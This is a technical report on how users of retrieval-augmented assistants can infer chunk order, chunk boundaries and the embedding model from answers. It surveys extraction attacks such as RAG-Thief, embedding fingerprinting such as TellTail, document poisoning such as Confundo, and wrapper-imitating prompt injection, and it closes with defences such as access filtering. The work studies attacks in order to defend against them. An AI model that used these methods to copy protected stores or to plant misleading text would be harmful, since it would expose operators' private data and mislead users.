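Length and order of mention also overlap as clues. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that, in these engines, sources that appear earlier in an answer tend to receive more citations and cover more of its paragraphs, with correlations of about 0.3 in magnitude. If the assistant mentions policy chunk 2 first and also gives it the most space, the outsider therefore has less evidence than two independent clues would provide.

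### Relevance or position

A model can mention a chunk first because the chunk comes first in the prompt or because it best answers the question. In Gienapp and colleagues' experiment, the best match was also the first passage in the list, so both may have contributed to the correlation of 0.29.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, show how misleading the combination can be. They had GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions using a web search that returned five pages at a time. The model cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place.

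They then selected 113 pairs of pages from the same search that appeared to support the same fact. They swapped the two pages in each pair, kept the rest of the recorded conversation fixed and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again. A page was 7.9 points more likely to be cited in the higher position, but this result was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. In a separate set of 56 pairs, the difference was zero. The swapped pairs aren't a random sample of all the pages, so these differences can't simply be subtracted from the 42-point gap. Even so, most of that gap probably comes from the relevance and quality of the pages at the top.

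*Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) also found little benefit in moving the correct legal provision from fifth place to first. Including the provision in the prompt mattered much more. However, the model answered almost as well without any retrieved text, so it had little need to depend on the order. Without retrieved text, it couldn't answer as well about a private leave policy that it had never seen in training.

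Both of these studies measured whether the model cited a source, or the right source, but not how early it did so. Position has a clearer effect on which source the model cites first. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave six models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of product reviews that differed in only one respect. When that difference was their order, the models almost always cited the first review first, with odds of more than 1,700 to 1 in its favour for every model.

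Relevance was about as decisive, though. When one review was about the wrong product, the models nearly always cited the other one first, even though Vishwakarma and colleagues switched the order between trials. So the first citation reveals position reliably only when little else separates the sources. If policy chunks 1 and 2 overlap and both contain the same rule, little else may separate them, and the model may well cite the one that comes first in the prompt. The outsider would need citations that distinguish the two chunks, for example by page number. Across all the tests, about 86% of answers cited only one source, so they could not reveal the order of the remaining sources.

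With longer lists, the effect is strongest near the top. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) picked documents at random from lists of up to ten, moved each one to different positions and recorded how much earlier or later the model cited it. Because the choice was random, relevance can't explain the average result. The table shows the change for GPT-4o-mini in two of their six subject areas. A positive number means an earlier citation.

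| Place in the prompt | Recommending shop products | Answering questions about news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.77 | +0.70 |
| 2 | +1.78 | +0.45 |
| 3 | +0.67 | −0.01 |
| 4 | +0.06 | −0.13 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| 10 | −0.78 | −1.29 |

The shop task asked the model to choose and rank the best five products, so position in the prompt could affect the ranking itself. Questions about news are closer to what people ask a document assistant, and for these, even putting a chunk first moved its citation forward by less than one place on average. Claude 3.5 Haiku was less sensitive in all six areas, with gains of 0.31 to 1.61 places from being first. An outsider can take early mention as some evidence that a chunk was among the first two or three, but can infer almost nothing about the order of chunks in the middle of the prompt.

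Formatting can also affect how often a chunk is cited. Selvam and Ghosh prepared two versions of the same page, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists or tables. The structured version received half a citation more per answer, with the effect of position averaged out. A policy chunk that consists of a bulleted list might therefore get more citations than its neighbours without being placed above them.

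In the leave-policy example, the effect of relevance depends on the layout rule. Suppose the user asks about leave for a long trip, and the answer covers policy chunk 2 before policy chunk 1. If the developer puts the best match first, the answer follows the context order. If the developer uses document order, policy chunk 1 comes first in the context, and the model has moved policy chunk 2 forward because it fits the question. An outsider who assumed that the answer followed the context order would then be wrong about that order but right about the retrieval rank. That may be enough for someone trying to identify the search model from the ranking.

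An experimenter can settle this by swapping two chunks and leaving everything else alone, but an outsider can only change the question they ask, which may change both the relevance of the chunks and their order.

### What repetition adds

The outsider can ask for the same summary many times, record the position of each recognisable chunk in every answer, and sort the chunks by average position. If the answers get the order wrong in different ways, the errors tend to cancel out.

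The benefit can be worked out with a simple model. Let T be a chunk's true place in the prompt and X_i its place in answer i, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the two have a correlation of r, then

X_i = rT + √(1 − r²) · e_i,

where e_i is an error with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to T. Averaging n answers leaves the term rT as it is. If the errors are independent, averaging also divides the variance of the error term by n. The correlation between the average place and the true place is then

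R_n = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n).

For r = 0.29, Gienapp and colleagues' average for GPT-4o, this gives about 0.69 after 10 answers and 0.86 after 30. At 0.86, about 83% of chunk pairs would be in the right order, so an outsider sorting four chunks would get one of the six pairs wrong on average.

This is an idealised calculation, and nobody has shown that an attack performs this well. It treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one and assumes that every answer mentions every chunk, but GPT-4o cited fewer than half of its passages. It also treats 0.29 as a correlation with the context order, although relevance may account for part of it.

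The assumption of independent errors matters most. Some of the variation between answers is random. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from identical conversations, GPT-5.4 reversed 15% of its choices about whether to cite a page. They estimate that the variance from this noise shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of repeats. But they attribute only 45% of the variation in one of their measured effects to such noise. The rest came from lasting differences between the cases, which repeating the test would not remove.

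Errors in the order of mention can persist in the same way. If a share c of the error variance is common to all the answers, the formula becomes

R_n = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)(c + (1 − c)/n)).

The table uses r = 0.29 and three illustrative values of c. No one has measured c for the order of chunks in summaries.

| Share of the error that recurs | 1 answer | 10 answers | 30 answers | Limit with endless answers |
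|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

If only a fifth of the error recurs, the correlation cannot exceed 0.56, and most of the possible gain comes from the first ten answers.

Some errors seem very likely to recur across answers. A model that explains a leave policy will probably begin with the basic entitlement and leave the exceptions until later, whatever the order of the chunks. Relevance has the same effect, since the same chunk fits the question best every time. After 30 answers, the outsider may have inferred a very stable order that reflects the model's habits more than the prompt.

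Rewording the request could break some of these habits. For example, the outsider might ask for an overview for new staff, then for a list of changes a manager should know about. But rewording also changes the search, so the average may mix several context orders instead of approaching a single true one.

When follow-up questions reuse the same chunks, the prompt also contains the model's earlier answers. The model may repeat their order, so its errors are less independent. Asking the identical question in a new conversation normally gives the same search results, but the outsider learns nothing new if the product reuses stored answers or the model always picks the most probable next token. If the system shuffles the chunks for every request, there is no fixed order to recover.

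Rewording does the least harm when the developer keeps chunks in document order. Policy chunk 1 then comes before policy chunk 2 in every prompt that contains both, so the outsider can combine answers to many different questions. This reveals the order of the policy itself, not the ranking.

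## How answers reveal where one chunk ends and the next begins

Chunk boundaries don't change with the question or the order of chunks in the context, so an outsider who suspects that the leave policy is cut at token 512 can look for the same cut in later answers.

No published study seems to have measured how often an outsider can recover chunk boundaries or sizes from a system's answers. Research on chunking mostly tests how the settings affect accuracy.

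### Signs of a cut in the text

The clearest sign of a chunk boundary is a quotation that stops partway through a sentence, as it might at token 512 of the leave policy. The answer may instead include a remark that the passage is incomplete. But models also quote half a sentence when only that half is relevant, so the outsider needs to find the same break in answers to different questions.

A chunk can also begin just after a noun that its first sentence depends on. Policy chunk 3 might open with "They must apply six weeks in advance", while the noun that "they" refers to is in chunk 2, just before token 769. If the search doesn't return chunk 2, the model has to guess which staff the rule covers or leave them vague. An answer with a precise deadline but no clear group of staff therefore suggests that a chunk starts just before the deadline.

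Missing headings can have the same effect. Google Cloud's Agent Search lets developers add headings to chunks from the middle of a document, but this option is off by default. Without it, a chunk from the middle of a section on sabbaticals may not contain the word "sabbatical".

Sometimes the detail in every answer ends at the same point. If the policy lists eight steps for requesting a long absence and token 512 falls after step five, a model that receives only policy chunk 1 can describe at most five steps. A single answer with five steps proves little to someone who hasn't seen the policy, since the model may have shortened the list or the policy may have only five steps. Asking what happens after step five would help, because that question would probably retrieve policy chunk 2.

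All these signs depend on a neighbouring chunk being missing from the prompt. When both neighbours are in the prompt, the outsider can instead look for a rule that appears in the summaries of two sources. If the chunks overlap, the shared rule will appear near the end of one summary and near the start of the other. If the store holds two editions of the policy, shared rules will appear throughout both summaries.

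Separate bullets or headings for each source show the boundary less precisely. If the summary of policy chunk 1 ends with carrying over leave and the summary of policy chunk 2 begins with the same topic, the outsider knows that the cut is near that topic, but not the exact word where the text was split. Bullets in an ordinary summary are much weaker evidence, since each one may combine several passages.

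### Labels copied from the prompt

Some developers tell the model to copy part of the wrapper. *KohakuRAG* (Yeh, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering technical questions that puts a bracketed marker before each retrieved piece of text, containing the name "ref_id" and the document's identifier. The model must answer in a fixed format, with one field for the identifiers of the documents it used.

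This marker identifies the document but not the piece of text. With the leave policy, all three policy chunks would carry the same marker, so an answer that cited it would not reveal the boundaries between them. But KohakuRAG also stores a more detailed identifier for each piece, made up of document, section, paragraph and sentence numbers. A developer who put that identifier in the marker would reveal the exact position of every piece the model cited.

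Citations can also be wrong. Yeh and colleagues examined 2,583 answers from several models and found errors in 24.8% of them. In 23.6% of the answers with errors, or about 6% of all answers, the model gave the right answer but cited the wrong documents. An outsider who trusts such a citation will assign a passage to the wrong source and may look for a boundary in the wrong place.

Models can mention document labels when answering ordinary questions, even when nobody asks for sources. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies how planted documents can mislead a retrieval system and prints some of the system's answers. The prompt template numbers the five retrieved documents from 1 to 5. When asked whether therapy or medication is better for chronic insomnia, the model began with "According to Document 4". Its answer to a question about lowering blood sugar referred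 to "Documents 1-5", which reveals the number of retrieved passages. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the labels appeared.

A wrapper can even contain the total number of chunks. OGX's *Vector Stores Configuration*, a settings guide for software with a file search function, includes a template for the line above the search results, where the program fills in the number of relevant chunks it found. If the model repeats that line, the outsider learns k even when the answer cites only two sources.

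Page numbers can show roughly where a chunk ends, but not the exact point. The two consecutive chunks that Microsoft prints from the NASA book both carry page number 9, so the cut between them is somewhere on that page.

### Joining passages that overlap

An outsider who has recovered some text word for word can use the overlap to locate boundaries exactly. Let A and B be two recovered passages. The program needs

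m(A, B) = the largest m for which the last m tokens of A equal the first m tokens of B.

The program calculates this for every pair of passages, in both directions. It ignores very short matches, since one passage may end with "of the" and another may start with it by chance. It then merges the pair with the longest match by writing A, then B without its first m tokens. The merged text replaces the two passages, and the program repeats the process until no long match is left.

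With complete copies of the leave-policy chunks, the two joins go like this:

| Join | Matching text | Length of the merged text |
|---|---|---|
| Policy chunk 1 with policy chunk 2 | Tokens 385–512 | 512 + 512 − 128 = 896 tokens |
| The result with policy chunk 3 | Tokens 769–896 | 896 + 432 − 128 = 1,200 tokens |

The travel guide matches nothing and stays separate. The order of the passages in the context doesn't matter, because the matches alone determine how they fit together. The repeated passages reveal the developer's settings, and merging also rebuilds the document.

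A new chunk starts wherever a repeated passage starts. In the merged policy, the repeated passages start at tokens 385 and 769, so the step from one chunk to the next is 769 − 385 = 384 tokens. Each repeated passage is 128 tokens long, which is the overlap. The chunk size is the step plus the overlap:

384 + 128 = 512 tokens.

If policy chunk 1 is complete, the outsider could count its tokens. The calculation is more useful when part of the chunk is missing. Suppose the recovered copy begins at token 300. The repeated passages then start at positions 86 and 470 in the merged text, and the difference is still 384. The outsider needs text from three consecutive chunks, including both complete overlaps and everything between them, because a single overlap gives its own length but not the chunk size.

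In a longer document with the same settings, another chunk would start at token 1,153, and the next repeated passage would run from there to token 1,280. Fixed-size cutting becomes more credible if the outsider finds that passage, but if the repetition turns up somewhere else, the system probably uses another method.

### What the default settings add

An outsider doesn't have to calculate every setting, because vendors publish their defaults and recommendations. Google Cloud's *Fine-tune RAG transformations*, updated in June 2026, gives the defaults for its RAG Engine, and OpenAI's *Vector Stores* gives those for file search. Chen and colleagues found the table's defaults for LlamaIndex, a software library for building retrieval systems, in its documentation in August 2026. The sample code comes from LlamaIndex's *Node Parser Usage Pattern*.

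| Product | Chunk size in tokens | Overlap in tokens | Step in tokens | Overlap in words, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Search (recommended) | 512 | 128 | 384 | 94 |
| OGX | 512 | 128 | 384 | 94 |
| OpenAI file search | 800 | 400 | 400 | 293 |
| Google RAG Engine | 1,024 | 256 | 768 | 188 |
| LlamaIndex sentence splitter | 1,024 | 200 | 824 | 147 |
| LlamaIndex sample code | 1,024 | 20 | 1,004 | 15 |

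The last column uses Microsoft's estimate that 8,191 tokens are about 6,000 English words. An outsider who finds even one repeated passage of roughly 94 words therefore has a reason to try an overlap of 128 tokens and the default chunk size that goes with it, 512 tokens. The match doesn't identify the product, because Azure's recommendation and OGX's defaults are the same.

Defaults can also rule products out. Google Cloud limits chunks in Agent Search to 500 tokens by default and accepts no higher value, so an 800-token chunk must come from something else. OpenAI adds at most 20 chunks to the prompt by default, so an answer that cites source 25 would suggest a different product or a changed setting.

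OpenAI's 50% overlap makes the repetition harder to interpret. Every token except those near the start or end of a document belongs to two chunks, so the repeated passages follow one another without a gap. An outsider who only notes which rules appear twice would find that nearly all of them do. They would have to record which two sources share each rule to locate a boundary.

The main limitation is that developers can change the default settings. *Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026) describes a prototype for the Rubin Observatory with 1,000-character chunks and a 50-character overlap. That overlap is about nine words, which is easy to miss in an answer. A default is a good first guess, but the outsider still has to test it against the next boundary.

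### Chunks of varying length

The calculation assumes that the splitter cuts after a fixed number of tokens, but many splitters avoid breaking sentences. LlamaIndex describes its sentence splitter as keeping sentences and paragraphs together where possible, and Cloudflare's AI Search splits text at paragraphs first, then at sentences. Such systems leave few sentence fragments for an outsider to find. The distance between chunk starts also varies, so an outsider can no longer calculate the exact chunk size from two repeated passages.

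Averaging can recover some of the lost precision, but an outsider would need many boundaries from the same store. Microsoft's splitter avoids breaking sentences. With a limit of 2,000 characters and no overlap, it divided the NASA book into 85 chunks, and with an overlap of 500 characters, it produced 113. Reducing a fixed step from 2,000 characters to 1,500 would give the same number (85 × 2,000/1,500 ≈ 113). Chunk lengths vary, but over a whole book the average step stays close to what the settings imply.

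The overlap can be misleading too. Microsoft produced its two printed NASA chunks with a splitter from LangChain, another software library, and set the overlap to 200 characters, but the chunks share only 84. The splitter cuts at natural breaks where it can, so it repeated only the last line. An outsider who joined these chunks correctly would find the boundary but would put the overlap at less than half its setting.

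In that example, the program also split the PDF into pages before it cut each page into chunks. The average page had 189 tokens, fewer than the maximum chunk size, so many pages probably became a single chunk with no overlap. The boundaries of those chunks are page breaks, which anyone with a similar copy of the document can see. Google Cloud's *Parse and chunk documents* describes a layout parser that uses headings and lists to improve chunking. An outsider could guess many of the resulting boundaries from the document's structure, but couldn't calculate a chunk size from them.

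### Missing and misleading repetition

Some systems use chunks that don't overlap. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests such chunks, each 80 to 140 tokens long, and discards very short ones. The joining procedure fails without overlap. But if the outsider can match the halves of sentences split between chunks, the distance between consecutive breaks is the chunk size.

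More developers may drop overlap for reasons unrelated to privacy. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, varied the splitting method, chunk size and overlap in one retrieval system. Overlap brought no measurable benefit and made indexing more expensive, while splitting at sentences was the most cost-effective method. A developer who followed both findings would remove the repeated passages and most of the broken sentences. The study used one data set and one answering model, so its results may not hold for every store.

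Other systems remove the repetition after the search. IBM documents a retrieval method that adds neighbouring chunks to each chunk it finds, merges their overlapping text and passes the result to the model as one chunk. With a window of two chunks on either side and the settings from the leave policy, the merged passage could be 4 × 384 + 512 = 2,048 tokens long. An outsider could detect only the edges of this passage and might mistake 2,048 tokens for the chunk size.

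The Rubin Observatory paper describes a similar separation, in which the system matches the question against small chunks but gives the model the larger parent chunks that contain them. Answers can then reveal where the parent chunks end, but not where the smaller chunks do.

Repetition can also have causes other than chunk overlap. When KohakuRAG finds a matching sentence, it adds the paragraph around it, so the same sentence appears twice. Several versions of the question may also retrieve the same piece of text. On 41 questions, Yeh and colleagues found that removing exact duplicates shortened the retrieved text by 35.0%, and that also removing pieces contained in larger ones brought the total reduction to 51.4%. None of this repetition came from an overlap setting. An outsider could recognise some of these cases because the repeated sentence is in the middle of a paragraph, whereas a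 real overlap would be at the edge of a chunk.

### Paraphrase and inexact copies

Ordinary-looking questions mostly produce paraphrases, which the joining procedure can't match. Even an explicit request to repeat the text may not return it exactly. In *Pirates of the RAG*, Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues (2024) ask a system to repeat its chunks in a set format, then use the layout of the answer to separate the chunks. They warn that the same chunk may return with a few different tokens or with synonyms, so they compare embeddings to recognise duplicates. This can show that two passages are nearly the same, but not at which token they begin to overlap.

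One altered word can hide the overlap between two chunks from an outsider. Suppose the model copies policy chunk 1 but writes "employees" for "staff" in the middle of the overlap. Any match has to run from the first token of policy chunk 2 to the last token of policy chunk 1, so the 128-token match disappears, usually without leaving a shorter one. The outsider can allow for a few differences, but that also makes false matches more likely.

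An outsider can still roughly estimate chunk size from paraphrased answers. Suppose each rule in the policy takes about 40 tokens, and separate summaries suggest that neighbouring chunks share three rules and that a new chunk starts every ten rules. Each chunk would then hold about 13 rules, or 13 × 40 = 520 tokens. If both counts could be wrong by one rule, the range is 440 to 600 tokens, which fits a default of 500 or 512 but not 800 or 1,024. This only works if the model keeps the shared rules in both summaries and the outsider knows roughly how long the rules are.

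Converting words into tokens adds another error. Microsoft estimates that 94 words are about 128 tokens. But Chen and colleagues put passages of 223 to 230 words at 430 to 500 tokens, or about two tokens per word, perhaps because their documents use many technical terms. At that rate, 94 words would be nearly 190 tokens, and the outsider might guess that the splitter used LlamaIndex's default overlap of 200 tokens. A program can count the tokens in the exact text, but models divide text into tokens differently, and the outsider may not know which method the splitter used.

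Invented text in a quotation can also prevent chunks from being joined. If the model finishes policy chunk 1 in its own words, the end of the recovered passage no longer matches anything in policy chunk 2. Repeated answers might still expose the boundary, because the model can copy the same text up to token 512 each time but must invent what follows, which may differ between answers. A quotation that stays the same up to one point and then varies would suggest a boundary there, but this test would fail if the model always invented the same ending.

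## What an attacker can do with the order and boundaries

Knowing that a new chunk of the leave policy starts every 384 tokens is useful to an outsider mainly if it helps them copy more of the policy, identify the company's search model or get the assistant to trust a planted document. Researchers have built attacks with each of these aims, but in most of them the attacker can see or do more than someone who only reads answers. Some of the attacks also work without knowledge of the order or boundaries.

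### Rebuilding a document from one chunk

An outsider can use the overlap between passages to find the next passage, as well as to join two already recovered. *Feedback-Guided Extraction of Knowledge Base from Retrieval-Augmented LLM Applications* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) automates this in an attack first called RAG-Thief and renamed CopyBreakRAG in a 2025 revision. Each query combines search text with an overt command. When a chunk comes back, the program uses words from the chunk's beginning and end as the next search text.

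Suppose the program has recovered policy chunk 2. The last 128 tokens of that chunk are also the first 128 of policy chunk 3, so a query made from them should retrieve policy chunk 3. Similarly, a query made from the first 128 tokens of policy chunk 2 should retrieve policy chunk 1.

Because some stores have no overlap between chunks, RAG-Thief also predicts the text before and after each chunk. A small language model writes five possible continuations and five possible lead-ins, each at least 1,000 tokens long. These guesses only have to resemble the real neighbouring text closely enough for the search system to find it. About once every ten queries, the program tries a random text unlike anything it has recovered, so that it doesn't get stuck on one subject.

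Jiang and colleagues found that popular frameworks put retrieved text into fixed templates. The one they list for LangChain puts "Context:" before the chunks, while ByteDance's Coze platform numbers them as recalled slices. The attack program RAG-Thief searches each answer for these patterns to separate the stored text from the model's own words.

Jiang and colleagues tested the attack on three stores of 100 chunks each, with three chunks per prompt and 200 queries. The table shows the share of chunks recovered, as a range over three answering models, next to the results for Qi and colleagues' earlier attack.

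| Store | RAG-Thief, topic unknown | RAG-Thief, topic known | Earlier attack, topic unknown | Earlier attack, topic known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 60–61% | 62–64% | 17–19% | 19–23% |
| Enron emails | 61–63% | 65–67% | 16–18% | 16–17% |
| Harry Potter | 76–78% | 80–81% | 8–9% | 30–35% |

RAG-Thief also recovered over 70% of the chunks from assistants that the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPTs and on Coze, using public data.

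Each store held only 100 chunks, while 200 queries that return three chunks each can return 600. In a store of 100,000 chunks, the same number of queries could reach at most 0.6%. The chunks were probably small too. The paper gives their maximum length as 1,500 words, but it also reports 124,141 words for the first five chapters of a Harry Potter book that has only 77,000 in total. Its token counts suggest that these figures are characters, which would make the largest chunks about 375 tokens long.

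Jiang and colleagues attribute the better results on Harry Potter to its continuous story, which makes the next passage easier to predict than the next email. The model that wrote the continuations may also have been trained on the book, but it couldn't have been trained on a private leave policy. Still, a model can easily predict a policy's structure, for example that a section on approval will follow one on applying for leave.

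These results depend on the open command, so they don't show what an outsider could rebuild with ordinary questions. Someone could ask "What does the policy say after the part about carrying over leave?" and get a paraphrase of the neighbouring chunk. IKEA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, moves between related topics in a similar way, but it collects knowledge rather than exact text. Later work has focused on better queries. *ALDEN* (2026) reports outperforming earlier attacks by estimating how a store's contents are distributed, but its tests included no defences, and generating each query requires a separate run on a dedicated graphics processor.

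### Identifying the embedding model

Two embedding models can rank the same chunks differently, so search results contain clues about which model produced them. An attacker may want to know the model because some attacks work best against a particular one. These attacks include planting documents that the search will favour and reconstructing a text from its vector.

Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, used only the set of chunks that a system returned, without their order. Their attacker has a copy of the document collection and a list of candidate models that includes the right one. The attacker runs the same question through each candidate and compares the results with the Jaccard index,

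J = |V ∩ C| / |V ∪ C|,

where V is the set of chunks from the real system and C is the set from the candidate. If the real system returns policy chunks 1 and 2 and the travel guide, and a candidate returns policy chunks 1, 2 and 3, they share two of four different chunks and J is 0.5. Any value below 1 eliminates the candidate.

A language model wrote 7,433 questions about the documents. With three chunks retrieved per question, 1,249 of the questions could each identify the right model among 13 candidates, and with five chunks, 4,547 could. Most of these questions would look ordinary. The researchers also tried strings of random letters on AnythingLLM, a program for building document assistants. The language model usually refused to answer, but the attacker needed only the retrieved chunks, which AnythingLLM still displayed.

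Raelijohn and colleagues suggest discarding chunks whose similarity to the question falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.75 left only eight questions that could single out the model, but it also cut the share of relevant documents that one small embedding model found in its first 1,000 results from 97% to 39%. A larger model, e5-large-v2, lost no relevant documents, but the threshold removed almost none of its results, so it would probably get little protection.

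An outsider can't use this method on the leave-policy assistant because they have no copy of the store. Garra and colleagues avoid the need for a copy with TellTail, which builds a substitute collection from the passages the system displays and runs the candidate models on that. They tested it on 53 embedding models, 19 of which were on the attacker's list. For the other 34, the attacker had to conclude that the model was unknown.

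When the system showed its passages in ranked order, 20 questions on unrelated subjects gave the right result every time, even if the attacker saw only the top two passages. Without the order, the same questions gave the right result at most 58% of the time. An attacker who always answered "unknown" would have been right 64% of the time, since 34 of the 53 models weren't on the list. Most of the useful information from these questions therefore came from the order. But an attacker who couldn't see the order could compensate by asking 20 questions about one subject, which forces models to choose between similar passages. This raised the success rate to about 95% when five passages were visible.

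| Attack | What the attacker must see | What else the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Inference Attack | The chunks, in any order | The document collection, and a list that includes the right model | One suitable question can be enough |
| TellTail, unrelated questions | At least two passages in ranked order | A list of candidate models | 100% with 20 questions |
| TellTail, questions on one subject | At least five passages, in any order | A list of candidate models | About 95% with 20 questions |
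| TellTail, optimised queries | Only the written answer | A list of candidate models, and a subject that the store covers | 92.5% with 190 queries |

An outsider who had inferred the order of passages from summaries would find it hard to adapt TellTail's first method, which accepts a candidate model only if the ranked passages match for all 20 questions. If the outsider got the order right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, all 20 would be right in only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of attempts. Accepting a few mismatches would make similar models harder to tell apart. The outsider would also need the text of the passages to run the candidate models, and summaries don't provide it.

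The answer-only version doesn't require the order. In each query, the attacker asks the assistant to describe its retrieved context, adds a harmless question, such as one about George Washington, and ends with a string of tokens. A program has optimised that string so that one candidate model, and preferably no other, will retrieve passages about an unrelated subject such as Harry Potter. If the answer describes Harry Potter, the system probably uses that candidate.

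Garra and colleagues also tried this on OpenWebUI, a widely used assistant program that rewrites questions before searching. They enabled reranking as well, and the success rate fell to 83.0%. Rewriting caused most of the decline, even though the attacker had first told the assistant to pass the next message to the search unchanged.

### Planting text that survives the cut

An attacker can plant a document only if they can add text to the store, which the outsider in the leave-policy example can't do. But some assistants index web pages or customers' messages, and anyone who writes one of those can add text. If the splitter cuts the planted text in two, the halves may not match the target question or change the answer. An attacker who knows where the boundaries fall could fit the whole text inside one chunk.

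How much this helps depends on the length of the text and the overlap. Suppose a planted text of L tokens lands at a random position in a long document, and L is no greater than the chunk size s. With an overlap of o tokens, the probability that no chunk contains all of it is

max(0, (L − 1 − o)/(s − o)).

With 128-token chunks and no overlap, a 40-token text has about a 30% chance of being split so that no chunk contains all of it. With the leave policy's settings, the chance is 18% for a 200-token text and zero for anything up to 129 tokens, because the overlap keeps a text that short whole in at least one chunk. Knowing the boundaries is therefore most useful to someone planting a long text in a store with little overlap.

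Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, confirm that chunking weakens several earlier attacks of this kind, but they also show how an attacker can manage without knowing the boundaries. They trained a small language model to write planted texts of at most 40 tokens. During training, a program cut each text at a random point and scored both pieces on whether a search system would retrieve them and whether they would produce the intended answer. The training used only the better score,

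max(R(first piece), R(second piece)),

so the model learned to write texts in which at least one piece still works after a cut.

The attacker in these tests could not query the target system and didn't know its settings. With 128-token chunks and Llama 3 8B as the answering model, Confundo produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer to 88% of questions about Harry Potter, compared with 54% for the best earlier attack. It had the highest success rate at every chunk size tested. As chunks grew, some earlier attacks improved, but Confundo did slightly worse because a short planted text makes up less of a large chunk.

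Hu and colleagues didn't measure how much an attacker would gain from knowing the boundaries. Their attack succeeded 88% of the time without that knowledge, so the gain can't be very large in that setting. Confundo also makes it less useful to identify the embedding model. Hu and colleagues trained it against three embedding models at once, and nearly every other search system they tried also retrieved the texts it produced.

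### Imitating the wrapper

An attacker can also plant a document containing text that resembles the developer's wrapper. The model may then mistake part of the document for a separate source or for the developer's instructions. For example, the assistant might attribute a passage from an outside web page to the company's leave policy, and cite the policy for a rule that isn't in it.

This is a form of prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source changes what a model does. Jiang and colleagues note that the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks prompt injection as the top threat to applications built on language models.

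Of the four parts of context structure, only the wrapper matters here. An imitation should be more convincing if it uses the same labels and numbering as the real system. An outsider might learn these from an answer that repeats them, or guess them from a framework's published template, in which case keeping them secret doesn't help. Confundo's texts don't imitate wrappers, so its results don't show how much a matching label would add. The effect probably varies between models, since developers train some to treat retrieved text more cautiously than others do.

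### Whether the structure should be secret

Many products show users what the search returned. Garra and colleagues mention OpenWebUI and NVIDIA's ChatRTX, which can list retrieved passages beside the answer, leaving little structure to hide. Citations also need a label, such as "leave_policy.pdf, page 4", so that readers can check the source. Raelijohn and colleagues consider hiding the chunks as a defence but point out that users then couldn't verify where the information came from.

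Garra and colleagues conclude that developers should not treat the identity of the embedding model as a secret, and should instead defend against the attacks that knowing it makes possible. A similar argument applies to chunk size. Vendors publish their default values, and an attacker like the one in Confundo doesn't need them, so an unusual chunk size offers very little protection.

By contrast, *MARAGE* (2025), which describes another extraction attack, assumes that the operator wants to keep the whole prompt confidential because it may contain proprietary knowledge. Jiang and colleagues likewise assume that developers keep their stores private, and argue that a competitor with an exact copy could reproduce the product. Qi and colleagues cite a proposal to train models on low-risk text and keep high-risk text in an external store, partly for copyright reasons. That plan fails if users can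 copy the store through the assistant.

These assumptions about what operators want mostly concern the text itself. *MARAGE* requires the model to avoid outputs that directly match the retrieved data. A summary that reveals the order of four chunks without copying any of them would meet that requirement, but the prompt would no longer be fully confidential.

Specifying who may read the documents resolves much of the disagreement. If every employee can open the leave policy, an answer that reveals where a chunk ends gives them no information they couldn't get by reading the policy, and hiding the source would only make the answer harder to check.

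The risk is greater when users have different access rights. A file name such as "redundancy_plan.pdf" can disclose a secret even if the assistant never summarises the file. Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, warn that malicious users of a shared system may do reconnaissance before they try to extract private data. They propose encrypting each user's private chunks and decrypting them only for that user. Someone who fails the identity check can search only the public documents, so the answers can't reveal the structure of private ones.

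Encryption doesn't solve the problem when users may ask about a document but may not copy it. A company might license a reference work on terms that let its assistant answer questions about it but not reproduce long passages. The assistant has to search the text for every customer, so the company can't use encryption to shut any of them out. The overlap and the labels can help a customer reassemble the work from many short quotations, so the company has a reason to hide both, even though neither is confidential in itself.

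## Removing structure from retrieved text before the model reads it

A company that lets customers ask questions about a text but not copy it can remove much of the overlap between chunks, and much of their labelling, before the text reaches the model. A program can also put the chunks in an order unrelated to their ranking. These steps only matter for text that the user is allowed to ask about. The system shouldn't retrieve any other text, because leaving it out of the prompt protects it better than any later step.

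### Retrieving only what the user may read

A similarity limit reduces what unrelated text can retrieve but does little against questions close to the stored text, so it is not a form of access control. Zeng and colleagues let the search return only chunks within a set distance of the question. When the limit was so strict that no chunks came back, their attack copied nothing from the store. With a looser limit of 0.6 on the medical store, random web text retrieved 8 conversations instead of 178. Questions that named a disease retrieved 236 conversations with or without the limit, and the attack obtained 112 of its targets instead of 122. An ordinary question about leave is also close to the leave policy, so the search would still retrieve the policy under a distance limit.

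Access control depends on who is asking, regardless of the question. Each chunk has a list of the people or groups who may read its source file, and the search considers only chunks whose list includes the user.

The developer should apply this filter during the search, not to its results. Suppose an employee asks about leave during a reorganisation, and one of the four best matches comes from "redundancy_plan.pdf", which only managers may read. If the program takes the top four chunks and then drops that one, the employee's prompt contains three. Someone who knows that the system normally retrieves four could infer that it is hiding a relevant document. If the search skips forbidden chunks, it returns four permitted ones, and the number doesn't reveal that any were excluded.

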